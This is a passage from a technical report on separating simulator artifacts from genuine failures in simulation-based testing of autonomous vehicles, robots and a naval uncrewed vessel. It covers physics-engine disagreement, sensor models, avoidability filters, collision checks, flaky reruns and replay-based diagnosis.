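*RFW-W* (2026) tested how often physics engines give opposite results for the same scene, using 2,257 digital objects in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim. All four engines used the same weights and collision shapes. The researchers dropped each object from three heights in five orientations, then labelled its behaviour pass or fail against fixed thresholds. The four engines agreed on 81 per cent of the objects. For the other 19 per cent, about 430 objects, at least one engine's label must be wrong. MuJoCo and Genesis agreed more often than any other pair, on 94 per cent of the objects.

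The 81 per cent figure overstates the agreement, because engines can also agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it was 0.48. Engines that agree can still be wrong, since engines that use the same approximation can make the same error.

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) tuned three physics engines to match recordings of a 10-centimetre plastic cube tossed 550 times onto a wooden table. On average, the simulated cube's position differed from the real one's by about 14 per cent of the cube's width in Drake, 15 per cent in Bullet and 25 per cent in MuJoCo. But sometimes a simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced, and came to rest on a different face. A small error in simulating the bounce can therefore give the wrong result in a failure check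 that depends on which face is up.

The real friction coefficient, measured by tilting, was 0.18, but the tuned values that gave the best match were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. These differences apparently compensate for other simplifications in each engine. A tester therefore can't assume that a carefully measured value will give the most accurate motion, or that a value tuned in one engine will work in another.

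*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer engines, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, with motion-capture recordings on 14 tasks and found that none was accurate on all of them. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving fabric and the deformation of soft solids. The study left most settings at their defaults, so a team that tuned them carefully could probably get more accurate results.

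Engines also seem to disagree most in the scenarios a failure search concentrates on. When Sorokin and colleagues ran the same driving scenarios in a crude and a detailed simulator, most of the agreement came from scenarios in which nothing failed. None of these studies covers boats, though, and *GAUGE* leaves out fluids. For the vessel, whose motion depends mainly on water, they show only that engineers can't assume simulators will agree.

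### Sensors: noise, clutter and odd images

Simulated sensors can produce data unlike anything a real sensor would. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of research on rare driving situations, concludes that simulators often reproduce sensor noise and variable weather poorly. It counts 21 papers that use the simulator CARLA and 12 that use LGSVL, which its developers no longer maintain. A flaw in one popular sensor model can therefore affect many published studies. Afzal and colleagues' respondents also mentioned satellite positioning and radio links, which are hard to simulate together with the terrain that blocks their signals.

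Missing noise usually makes a test too easy. If the vessel's simulated radar never picks up echoes from waves, the autonomy never has to tell a wave from a small boat, and the search can't reveal that it confuses them. But noise-free data can also cause false failures. Many systems treat a sensor as frozen if it repeats exactly the same reading. Suppose the simulated vessel waits at anchor in flat water with noise-free positioning. Every position reading is identical, so the autonomy declares the receiver broken and shuts down, and the failure check records a lost vessel. The log resembles a real receiver fault, but a real receiver's readings are rarely identical.

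When a search controls the sensor noise, a noise model that treats each error as independent can also make a genuine failure look much less likely than it is. Suppose the model assumes that a radar's bearing error is equally likely to fall left or right at each sweep. Twenty errors in a row to the left then have a chance of about one in a million, and adaptive stress testing will penalize a run that needs them. But if the real radar is mounted slightly crooked, its errors tend to fall on the same side, and such a run is quite ordinary.

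Some tests skip the sensors and give the planner the true positions of everything nearby. This avoids image artifacts and saves computing time, but it hides every perception failure. *DriveFuzz* ran the full system with simulated cameras and laser scanners. Seven of the 17 new faults it found in Autoware, an open-source driving system, were in sensing and perception, so a test that skipped the sensors would have missed them. Some involved traffic lights and signs that the software detected but failed to label, and others involved the car's estimate of its own position.

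Some simulators now generate video with world models, neural networks that produce the next frames of a scene from earlier ones and a text description. Cui and colleagues have a separate category, conditioning failures, for runs in which the generated scene doesn't match what the tester requested. If the tester asks for fog and the model generates a clear day, a crash is not evidence about fog. Wang and colleagues found subtler errors. Generated objects often followed a path of the right general form, but with the wrong acceleration or the wrong transfer of momentum. A viewer may not notice these errors, but a system that estimates another boat's speed from video could misjudge when the boat will arrive.

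A failure may be genuine even if the image looks wrong. Suppose the renderer draws sunlight on the water as a hard-edged white rectangle, and the vessel's network fails to detect a boat beside it. No real camera would produce that rectangle, but the network reacts to patterns of brightness and edges, and real glare may contain a similar pattern. Something in the simulated image disturbs the network, and the testers still have to find out whether anything in real images has the same effect. An opponent might also create such a pattern deliberately, for instance by painting a hull.

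Testers can compare how the network performs on easy scenes in photographs and in rendered images. If it misses 2 per cent of boats in clear photographs and 30 per cent in equally clear rendered images, the rendering probably causes many of the misses. If it does well on both and fails only near the white rectangle, a weakness to glare becomes more plausible, and the testers can check for it with photographs taken into the sun.

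A *DriveFuzz* case shows how easily a tester could mistake a genuine fault for an artifact of a bad sensor model. At the bottom of a steep hill, where the road levels out, Autoware's laser scanner registered the road ahead as a large obstacle, and the car stopped and never moved again. The perception software had accepted the scanner's data without checking it, and the geometry would be similar on a real hill. Autoware's developers confirmed the fault.

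### Scenarios that could not happen

Scenario generators can place actors in physically impossible positions. If a generator puts a fishing boat partly inside a pier, the physics engine will separate them as soon as the run starts, and according to NVIDIA's documentation, bodies created in overlap may fly apart violently. In one robot benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found objects that started inside the surface meant to support them. The sign of this artifact is overlap at time zero, before the autonomy has done anything.

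Maps can be wrong as well. One of the three CARLA faults reported in *DriveFuzz* was a map that listed a dead end, blocked by gas tanks, as a normal lane. The planner sent the car down it, and the car got stuck. *DriveFuzz* notes that a real car with an outdated map could make the same mistake. The equivalent for the vessel would be a chart showing open water where the simulator has a breakwater. If the vessel is supposed to notice obstacles missing from its chart, getting stuck is a genuine failure, even though the chart is wrong only because of a mistake in the test.

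The same search found that Autoware planned impossible routes when it received a goal it could not reach, or one facing the wrong way along a lane. The developers confirmed these as faults in Autoware. A driving system ought to refuse a goal it can't reach, even if a strict tester might reject such goals as invalid.

### Failures that no controller could avoid

A scenario can obey every physical law and still leave the autonomous system no way to avoid failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to return such scenarios. In one experiment, two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the amount of noise in the cars' sensors. It returned 25 failures, all caused by pedestrians. Typically, the lead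 car had stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to the car.

The failure check partly caused this result. It recorded a failure whenever a pedestrian was within half a metre of the lead car, no matter which of them had moved. The search could therefore easily produce failures without any mistake by the car.

Corso and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. The first change uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions occur if everyone follows them. The rules define a safe distance from braking ability. With no reaction delay, a car moving at speed $v$ towards someone standing still needs

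$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $a$ is the braking the rules require. Corso and colleagues set $a$ at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so a car at 11.1 metres per second (40 kilometres an hour) needs 9 metres. When the situation becomes dangerous both lengthwise and sideways, the car has to respond as the rules require, for example by braking at least that hard. Any time step in which it doesn't is improper. The new search counts a run $\tau$ as a failure only if it belongs to the original failure set $E$ and its improper share of time steps, $f_{\text{imp}}$, exceeds a chosen limit:

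$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}.$$

They also replaced the penalty for missing by a wide distance with a term based on $f_{\text{imp}}$, to guide the search towards improper driving. (As printed, the formula penalizes improper driving, which is probably a sign error.) In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. Part of that improvement follows from the new definition of failure.

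The second change rewards failures that differ from those already found. In the two-car experiment, this again produced 25 failures: pedestrians caused 15, a car caused four by getting too close to a pedestrian, and six were between the two cars. The ten not caused by pedestrians point to a possible weakness, compared with none before. Corso and colleagues did not test the two changes together. The cars also followed a simple standard formula for keeping their distance, so a full driving system might give different proportions.

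Whether a car is to blame is also a poor test of whether it could have avoided a collision. In one example, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, which is not at fault under the rules because it didn't move sideways. A cautious driver might still have stopped for someone walking steadily towards the road.

Other researchers test for avoidability directly. The idea of deliberately generating avoidable collisions dates back at least to a 2020 conference paper by Calò and colleagues, which *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) has a simple working definition. It looks at the last two seconds before impact and calls the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded

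$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5,$$

with $a = 6.5$ metres per second squared and distances in metres. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result as only weak evidence of a weakness that developers could correct.

The two-second window can lead testers to class a collision as unavoidable when the car is plainly at fault. Suppose a car on a narrow road drives at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) into a stationary lorry without braking. Two seconds before impact it is 60 metres away, but it needs 70.7 metres to stop. The collision is therefore unavoidable under the definition, although the lorry may have been in view for ten seconds. This happens at any constant speed above about 25 metres per second. A vessel takes far longer to stop than a car, so its testers would need a much longer window.

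Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoid the problem by using the vehicle's braking and acceleration to calculate starting positions from which at least one safe course of action exists. If the vehicle then crashes, the crash was avoidable. They found accidents and traffic violations in four open-source driving systems this way. The guarantee depends on accurate braking and acceleration figures, and it assumes that other road users obey traffic law.

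Their method also assumes that a system which handles the hardest cases will handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found exceptions in all four AI-based systems it tested. Each failed some of the less critical cases in one or two types of scenario, at rates between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent. These failures came from erratic behaviour in the driving systems themselves, though a failure surrounded by harder cases that pass looks very much like a simulator glitch. An irregular pattern of failures is therefore not proof of an artifact.

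A third approach changes the other drivers. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) put several vehicles on the road and ran the software under test in each one. According to the DoppelTest documentation, every vehicle should obey the rules and react properly to the others, so if something goes wrong, at least one copy of the software is responsible. The search found 123 violations in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, which Huai and colleagues sorted into eight kinds of bug. A newer method with a similar aim, described in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found 14 distinct collisions in Apollo, while DoppelTest found four.

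This removes reckless drivers from the test, but errors in the physics or the failure check can still make two blameless vehicles collide. It also doesn't test how the software copes with anyone who drives differently. For the vessel, it would suit a test of several uncrewed boats working together better than a test with fishermen.

### Hostile actors and the excuse of "unavoidable"

An unavoidable failure can be genuine rather than an artifact. If a simulated pedestrian walks into a stopped car, and a real pedestrian could do the same, the failure is genuine, although it gives the car's developers nothing to fix.

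Whether being rammed counts as a genuine failure depends on what the tester expects of the system. In several *DriveFuzz* scenarios, reckless drivers hit the car from behind or from the side. The car's laser scanner detected them coming, but the planner considered only objects in front, so the car did not try to accelerate or steer away. *DriveFuzz* lists this as a missing feature, but a filter based on blame would probably have discarded the same runs.

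There is even less reason to excuse the autonomy when the other boat is an attacker. The civilian filters are designed for collisions caused by mistakes or recklessness, but an attacker deliberately looks for positions that leave no escape.

Whether a failure was avoidable also depends on how far back the tester looks. Suppose a hostile boat doing 40 knots chases the vessel, which can do 20. Ten seconds before impact, nothing the vessel does may help. But if the vessel's radar picked up the boat 2 kilometres away, it had more than three minutes' warning, enough to turn towards an escort or call for help. An earlier decision to sail without an escort may have mattered more than any manoeuvre. Even when a collision is certain, the vessel can still handle it badly, for instance by firing at a nearby fishing boat.

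If the search can give the attacker any speed and perfect knowledge of the vessel's plans, the attacker will always win, and the navy learns only that it gave the attacker too much. The navy therefore has to set limits before the search starts, such as the attacker's top speed and what it can see. Within those limits, a collision that no software could prevent is still a genuine failure of the system in that mission. It may call for a faster hull, a better radar or different tactics, which the navy won't learn if a tester closes the case as "unavoidable".

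### Failure checks that mislabel a run

Failure checks can miss real collisions. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a simulated car in CARLA clipping the rear wheel of a bicycle. The bicycle falls over, but CARLA's collision detector reports nothing. The detector does report an almost identical crash in which the vehicles are in slightly different positions.

To find more of these cases, Fu and colleagues started from collisions that the detector had caught and changed them a little at a time. They recorded a missed collision whenever the three-dimensional boxes around the car and the other object overlapped by more than a set amount but the detector reported nothing. This method found 10 to 20 times as many missed collisions as *DriveFuzz*'s search did with the same check, and CARLA's developers confirmed them. In the *DriveFuzz* runs, the detector missed fewer than 0.03 per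 cent of collisions. That low figure is only partly reassuring, because a search that relies on the detector gets no feedback from a collision it misses and may move away from similar scenarios.

Boxes have their own weakness, since they cover space that the real object doesn't. Suppose the failure check represents the 12-metre vessel as a rectangle 4 metres wide. The real bow comes to a point, so each front corner of the rectangle is over empty water, 2 metres to the side of the bow. If another boat crossed that corner without touching the vessel, the check would still record a collision. The log would show overlapping outlines but no change in either boat's speed or heading, and a light scrape would look roughly the same.

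The timing of checks can also hide a collision. If positions are checked once a second, and a 6-metre boat meets the vessel head-on at a combined speed of 40 knots, the outlines overlap for only 0.87 seconds. Unless the physics engine stops the boats, they would pass completely through each other between two checks in about one in eight such encounters.

Distance thresholds go wrong when someone measures from the wrong point. *DriveFuzz* found a genuine failure of this kind in Autoware, which measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car and ignored the car's size, so the edge of the bumper hit things in a turn. The same mistake in a failure check can cause a false pass. If a rule requires 50 metres of clearance and the check measures between the centres of two 12-metre boats travelling in line, it will pass a gap of 38 metres between their hulls.

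### Lost commands and mismatched clocks

The software that connects the autonomy to the simulator can fail too. In one *DriveFuzz* run, a car controlled by Autoware turned left at an intersection, drifted wide and crashed into a building. CARLA was not applying Autoware's steering commands properly, though the crash looked like the result of poor steering control. The recorded commands showed Autoware steering harder and harder to the left as the car left its path, and CARLA's developers confirmed the fault. The paper notes that a mechanical fault in a real car could have the same effect.

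As with the blanked radar, the navy's testers should record such a run as an artifact and write a separate scenario for the real fault, a rudder that stops responding. If they logged each command when it was sent and when the simulator received it, they could find lost commands by comparing the two logs.

Timing artifacts arise when the simulation runs faster or slower than real time. Suppose the weekend search runs four times faster than reality, while the autonomy still takes 0.2 seconds to process each radar image. That delay becomes 0.8 seconds in simulated time. At 20 knots the vessel covers about 8 metres before it reacts, compared with 2 metres at sea, and some of its collisions will be caused only by the added delay. If the simulation runs at half speed, the delay shrinks to 0.1 seconds and the vessel reacts sooner than it would at sea, which can hide genuine failures. *DriveFuzz*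 deals with slow simulations by tying the driving software to the simulator's clock, so that the software waits for its data.

Waiting solves the problem of starved software, but it can also remove a real delay from the test. If the clock pauses while the autonomy software computes, even very slow software seems to react at once. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testers at nine companies working on autonomous driving and found that these testers still relied on physical tests where communication delays or hardware behaviour mattered. The vessel's testers could measure the delay on the real computer and add it to the simulation.

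Timing faults may also depend on the computer's load, so the same scenario can fail in one run and pass in the next. The third CARLA fault in *DriveFuzz* was similar in that the simulator occasionally gave inconsistent results.

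## Repeating a run and interpreting unstable failures

If the navy reruns one of its 200 collisions with the same settings, the vessel may pass well clear of the other boat. A few clean reruns like this are weak evidence that the collision was an artifact, because genuine failures can be flaky too.

### Why the same scenario ends differently

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, distinguish intentional from unintentional variation in simulators. A developer may program a simulated pedestrian to choose at random between several behaviours, and fixing the random seed should make those choices repeat. A fixed seed doesn't control unintentional variation, which comes from bugs or from components that don't run the same way twice. It can also fail to control the randomness it is meant to control. Foster,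 Hierons and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even when the seed stays the same.

Much of the unintentional variation comes from thread scheduling. A simulator moves traffic, draws images and reads sensors in separate threads, which can finish in a different order each run. A camera may capture a car just before it moves in one run and just after in the next. Many simulators have a stepped mode that runs these jobs in a fixed order, though bugs can break that order. The game engines inside many driving simulators may also be designed to put fast graphics ahead of repeatability.

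A different order can also change the arithmetic, because computers round after every addition. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The differences in a simulator are usually tiny, but traffic can amplify them. In one of Osikowicz and colleagues' scenarios, a car reaches a four-way stop at the same time as a red car. In some runs the first car gets through safely, and in others it gets stuck or hits the red car. The researchers suspect slight differences in position were responsible.

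Rendering adds variation because CARLA and BeamNG, another driving simulator, put random noise on every camera frame. Message timing also adds variation. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planning module always produces the same plan from the same inputs, but that timing determines which inputs it gets. If a position message arrives late, the planner works from an older position.

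Finally, the autonomy itself may use random numbers. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), a study of how to simplify unstable failing tests, includes a system that assigns lifts by a partly random search. The system's results therefore vary even though its simulator is deterministic.

### Which variation the fielded system shares

Variation in the physics engine's thread order exists only in the simulator, because the real vessel has no physics engine. Sensor noise, late messages and random numbers drawn by the vessel's software also occur on the real vessel. A collision that depends on a late radar message could therefore happen at sea, although how often it would happen there depends on the vessel's own computer.

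To find where variation starts, testers can record all of the autonomy's observations and actions in two runs and look for the first difference. The variation started in the simulator if an observation differs first, and in the autonomy if an action differs after matching observations. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin did this for 220 CARLA scenarios in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. All of them varied, and in nearly all the first difference appeared within the first few observations. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios varied, and the driving software's actions differed first in nine of those. Both simulators waited for the driving software at every step, so this comparison can miss variation caused by delays inside that software. The first difference also may not be the one that changed the result.

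Artificial variation in a simulator can still expose a genuine failure. Suppose the vessel hits a fishing boat only if the boat starts 3 centimetres further to the left, and rounding errors sometimes move it by that much. No real fishing boat holds its position to within 3 centimetres, so the same variation would occur at sea. The failure is therefore genuine, although the navy can learn little about how often it would happen at sea from how often it happens in the simulator.

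Fixing the autonomy's seed can mislead testers by making an intermittent failure look consistent. If the vessel's route planner draws random numbers, a fixed seed may produce the same collision in every rerun, while the fielded vessel would collide only occasionally. Another seed might never produce the collision. To measure how often the vessel fails, testers should vary the planner's seed and keep the simulator as steady as they can.

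### How often driving tests are unstable

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2023) generated random scenarios for five combinations of simulator and driving software, 1,000 for four of them and 100 for the slowest. They fixed the seeds they could, set the simulators to stepped mode and ran each scenario ten times. The share of scenarios that passed in some runs and failed in others depended heavily on the setup. In BeamNG, it was 1 per cent for a car alone on a single-lane road, but 22 to 74 per cent, depending on the safety requirement, when they added other traffic and a junction and kept the same driver. In CARLA, it was 6 per cent or below for Pylot, which divides driving among several modules, but reached 40 per cent for Transfuser, a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands.

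In a 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues ran a successor to Transfuser ten times through each of 128 CARLA benchmark scenarios. The number of safety violations varied in 40 of them, or 31 per cent. This measure is looser than Amini and colleagues', since a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as potentially flaky even though it always fails. In the most variable scenario, the artifact, a bug that let the car drive through a street barrier, occurred in every run. Only the number of collisions reported by CARLA's sensor varied, from zero to five.

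None of 200 scenarios in MetaDrive varied when repeated. The follow-up study found 96 flaky scenarios out of 220 (44 per cent) in a newer version of CARLA and three out of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The two simulators ran different scenarios and driving software, so the simulators alone may not explain the difference.

The navy's list looks more like the one Huai and colleagues examined, which came from automated failure search. Eight search tools had found 658 collisions in Apollo, and the researchers reran each one nine times. Each rerun reproduced 86 to 91 per cent of the collisions, but only 471 (72 per cent) recurred in all nine. Each rerun reproduced 50 to 68 per cent of the other 187. Most of the collisions were therefore stable, but a minority were very unstable.

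*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) points out that evaluating each scenario on only one simulator during a search risks producing flaky tests. When a search runs each scenario only once, a scenario that fails once in ten runs is recorded as a failure if it happens to fail on that run, and it then looks the same as one that always fails. Testers should therefore exclude the original failing run when they estimate how often a candidate fails.

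The computer's workload can also affect whether a run is repeatable. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), variation between repeated CARLA runs stayed within acceptable limits only when the computer ran at 75 per cent of capacity or less and each simulation stopped at the first collision. A search that keeps every processor busy could produce failures that never recur on an idle machine.

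### How many repeats are enough

Suppose a failure has probability $p$ of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ repeats all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a genuine failure with a 10 per cent chance per run, ten repeats miss it 35 per cent of the time and twenty miss it 12 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of a miss at or below $\alpha$, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

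With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent and a small $p$, this is about $3/p$.

| Chance of failure per run | Missed by 10 repeats | Missed by 20 repeats | Repeats needed for a 5% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on $p$ after a series of clean repeats. With 95 per cent confidence, ten clean repeats show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent, and twenty that it is below 14 per cent. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten repeats as a rule of thumb for checking how flaky a simulator is across 30 or more scenarios, but ten is too few to dismiss a single serious candidate failure. In three of Amini and colleagues' setups, two runs revealed only 37 to 71 per cent of the scenarios whose scores varied noticeably over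 ten runs.

The navy should set $p$ to the lowest failure rate it cares about. If the vessel will meet a situation 300 times during its service life, a 1 per cent failure rate means about three collisions. For that rate, the table gives 299 repeats, which may take too long. Foster and colleagues' CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average, and at that speed 299 repeats of one candidate would take one computer about 65 hours.

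Stopping at the first recurrence saves much of this time. Giving all 200 candidates 29 repeats each would take 5,800 runs. If the vessel's collisions recurred as often as Apollo's, the first repeat would reproduce about 176 of them. Even if the other 24 never recurred, giving each 28 more repeats would bring the total to only 872 runs. Stopping early shows which failures can recur, but a tester who wants to know how often they occur has to continue the repeats. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a scenario's score would vary, and these caught 76 to 93 per cent of the scenarios that did. Such a classifier could help decide which candidates to repeat, although they had to train a separate one for each pairing of simulator and driving software.

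These calculations assume that the repeats sample the conditions in which the failure first appeared. If a failure occurs only when the computer is fully loaded, twenty reruns on a lightly loaded computer do not test for it. If the simulator and the autonomy are both deterministic, a thousand identical reruns provide no more information than one.

Even when these assumptions hold, the fact that a failure doesn't recur is weak evidence that it is an artifact. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be a genuine failure that appears in 10 per cent of runs or a one-off glitch that will never recur. After ten repeats without the failure, there is still a 26 per cent chance that it is genuine, and after twenty an 11 per cent chance. If the alternative is an artifact that also appears in 10 per cent of runs, these repeats don't favour either explanation. A failure that recurs regularly can also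 be an artifact, as the street barrier shows.

### Whether to discard flaky failures

Many researchers drop the unstable cases. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023) discarded the 1 to 5 per cent of their cases that were flaky. They were training a program called SDC-Scissor to predict from a road's shape whether a car would leave its lane, and a case with two different results has no single label to learn from. They tested one car on an otherwise empty road, much like the setup in which Amini and colleagues found 1 per cent of scenarios flaky, so the policy removed little of their data. The same policy would remove 28 per cent of the collisions on Huai and colleagues' list.

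Discarding unstable failures has practical benefits in everyday software development, where an automated pipeline reruns the tests after each change and blocks the change if any test fails. Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) note in *SensoDat* that flaky tests break such pipelines and may reflect only a fault in the test code. If each of 200 tests failed at random in 1 per cent of runs, the pipeline would block 87 per cent of harmless changes, and developers would soon learn to ignore failed tests. Flaky tests also make repairs hard to confirm, since a failure that appears in 10 per cent of runs will often not appear in ten runs even if nobody has fixed it.

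However, a rule that discards every unstable failure is most likely to remove the low-probability failures that the search was run to find. Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten reruns for each of 40 flaky CARLA scenarios. Only one scenario contained something physically impossible, a street that disappeared beneath the car. In 11 others, the car or the surrounding traffic became unstable, for example when the car began turning round on the spot. The remaining 28 looked like ordinary driving that ended differently across reruns. Amini and colleagues argue that testers should discard only the physically impossible scenarios and investigate the rest. That seems right, but a physically possible failure can still be an artifact. They attribute the unstable driving, for example, to the simulator's autopilot.

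Huai and colleagues describe a failure that such a rule could easily have discarded. Apollo sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight, cutting off a vehicle waiting at a red light. It avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. But when they fed the planner the recorded inputs from a failing run, it produced the same faulty plan every time. The defect was in the planner, and message timing, which also varies in real cars, only determined whether the defect appeared.

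Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, found flaky tests in 31 of the 36 web services they studied. As a compromise, they built a tool that keeps such tests but edits them so that they fail at random less often. This makes sense when the unstable part is an incidental detail of a reply, such as a message that depends on when the test ran, but in the vessel's case it may be the collision itself.

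The navy can get most of the benefit of discarding flaky candidates without closing any cases. It can remove them from the tests that block software changes but keep them on the list for investigation, along with the number of failures and repeats. The risk of attack is another reason to keep these cases open. A hostile crew that learns to set up a situation in which the vessel fails 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of causing at least one failure in ten independent attempts.

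## Tracing a candidate to its cause by changing one thing

Repeating a collision shows the navy how often it recurs, but not why it happens. To find the cause, the testers can use controlled reruns. Zhou and colleagues give a detailed worked example in their study of the can that shot out of its basket. Their tool, SimuGuard, attaches to a robot benchmark's own test program. The method has five steps:

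1. Record the state of every object at every physics step, along with every command to the motors.
2. Replay the recording and check that every state matches.
3. Find the first event that the physics of the scene can't explain.
4. Replay the run again, changing one setting shortly before that event.
5. Apply the original failure check and see whether the verdict flips.

Exact replay requires more than a random seed. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its seed and feeds in the recorded motor commands from the first step, without running the control model. Starting from a state saved halfway through doesn't work, because the saved state leaves out the physics engine's cached data about touching surfaces. When Zhou and colleagues tried it, objects ended up millimetres to centimetres off course. In the LIBERO benchmark, all 400 replays matched when the tool also restored the solver's starting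 guess at each step, but none of 33 matched without it. Failure checks can also depend on values outside the physics. One check used the commanded gripper opening, and without that value only 7 of 12 replays reproduced the original verdict.

Recording added 3 to 23 per cent to the running time on two of the platforms. The navy would need its recorder in place before the weekend search begins, because a flaky collision may not recur in a rerun.

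### Finding the first implausible event

The can's speed jumped within a single 4-millisecond step, between two camera frames, so the video shows the can flying but not what launched it. SimuGuard therefore uses three tests to search the recorded numbers for the event.

The contact test first picks out any object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres in the next 240 milliseconds, and either fly free or keep hitting its container violently.

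Dropped objects can pass the contact test, so the gravity test compares the object's peak speed with the speed it would gain by falling through the same height $\Delta z$:

$$v_{\text{fall}} = \sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}.$$

The tool keeps the event only if the peak speed is more than 1.5 times $v_{\text{fall}}$. A can that drops 10 centimetres reaches 1.4 metres per second, so the tool ignores peak speeds up to 2.1 metres per second. The can would have to drop about 25 metres to reach 22 metres per second.

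The carrier test filters out motion that the robot causes indirectly, by moving another object. If the robot's base shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves as fast as the basket, and nothing is wrong with the physics. The tool discards the event unless the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever is carrying it.

Zhou and colleagues asked five robotics engineers to judge clips from the can task without knowing where each clip came from. The engineers found implausible motion in 37 of the 40 clips that the tool had flagged, a precision of 92.5 per cent, and in none of 20 difficult clips that it had not flagged. With the same thresholds, precision was only an estimated 26 per cent on the RoboLab benchmark and 30 per cent on RoboDojo. Many of the false flags on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding on a table and from objects dropping at the start of a run. A reviewer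 who watched 200 unflagged runs from these two benchmarks found only one artifact that the tool had missed.

The depth of the reported contact helps separate correct flags from false ones. On RoboDojo, 8 of the 62 checked flags for contacts shallower than 3 millimetres identified real artifacts, compared with 24 of the 38 for deeper contacts.

None of these thresholds would suit boats. A detector for the vessel would have to compare each boat's acceleration with what its engine, its rudder and the waves could produce, and the navy would have to measure the detector's precision from scratch. Suppose it flagged 60 of the 200 collisions and 30 per cent of the flags were correct. Only 18 of the 60 would contain an artifact, so a tester who closed all 60 would discard 42 candidates that contained none.

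The order of events also matters. If two hulls touch and the solver then throws one boat 50 metres, the throw is an artifact, but it came too late to cause the collision.

### Suppressing the event

Zhou and colleagues changed one setting, PhysX's limit on the speed at which it pushes overlapping objects apart. They first set it to 1 metre per second from the start of each run. Most of the can failures with an ejection became successes, but so did both of those without one. A small change early in a run alters every later contact, so a changed outcome could have many explanations. They then replayed the runs and applied the limit only from 0.1 seconds before the first ejection. Each replay matched its recording bit for bit up to that point, so any later difference had to come from the limit.

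Even then, a flipped verdict is limited evidence of the cause, because a run can pass by chance. Of the 21 can failures that contained an ejection, 18 passed with the limit, 14 with a can ten times heavier, and 12 with more solver iterations. But with more iterations the can still typically reached 11 metres per second, compared with 1.4 under the limit, so some of those runs probably passed because the can happened to land in the basket. Testers should therefore check whether their change removed the suspicious event as well as whether it changed the verdict.

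They also need to know how often the change flips verdicts on runs without an artifact. Zhou and colleagues applied short versions of the limit to 133 such runs, and no verdict changed.

The 18 rescues came from a limit on every object until the end of the run, which could have worked by altering some later contact. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues limited only the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the ejection to 0.2 seconds after it. They tested this on five RoboTwin benchmark tasks that involve thin-walled containers. The control model LingBot-VA had failed 40 runs that contained an artifact. With the short limit, 21 of them passed and the other 19 still failed. The model had also succeeded in 19 runs that contained an artifact, and 10 of those failed with the limit.

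Finding an artifact in a run doesn't show that it caused the outcome. This experiment supports blaming the simulator for only about half of the 40 failures. Artifacts can also produce false successes, which a failure search misses because it reports only runs that fail.

It would also be wrong to blame the model for all 19 remaining failures. The can runs with an artifact averaged about four each, and the short limit ends soon after the first, so a later ejection could still ruin the run. When the limit applied to every object until the end of the run, 32 of the 40 failed runs passed instead of 21. A narrow change like the short limit is better evidence about one event, while a broad change is better evidence about all the errors of that kind in the run. Testers would need both for a vessel collision with several position jumps.

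### From the event to the faulty line of code

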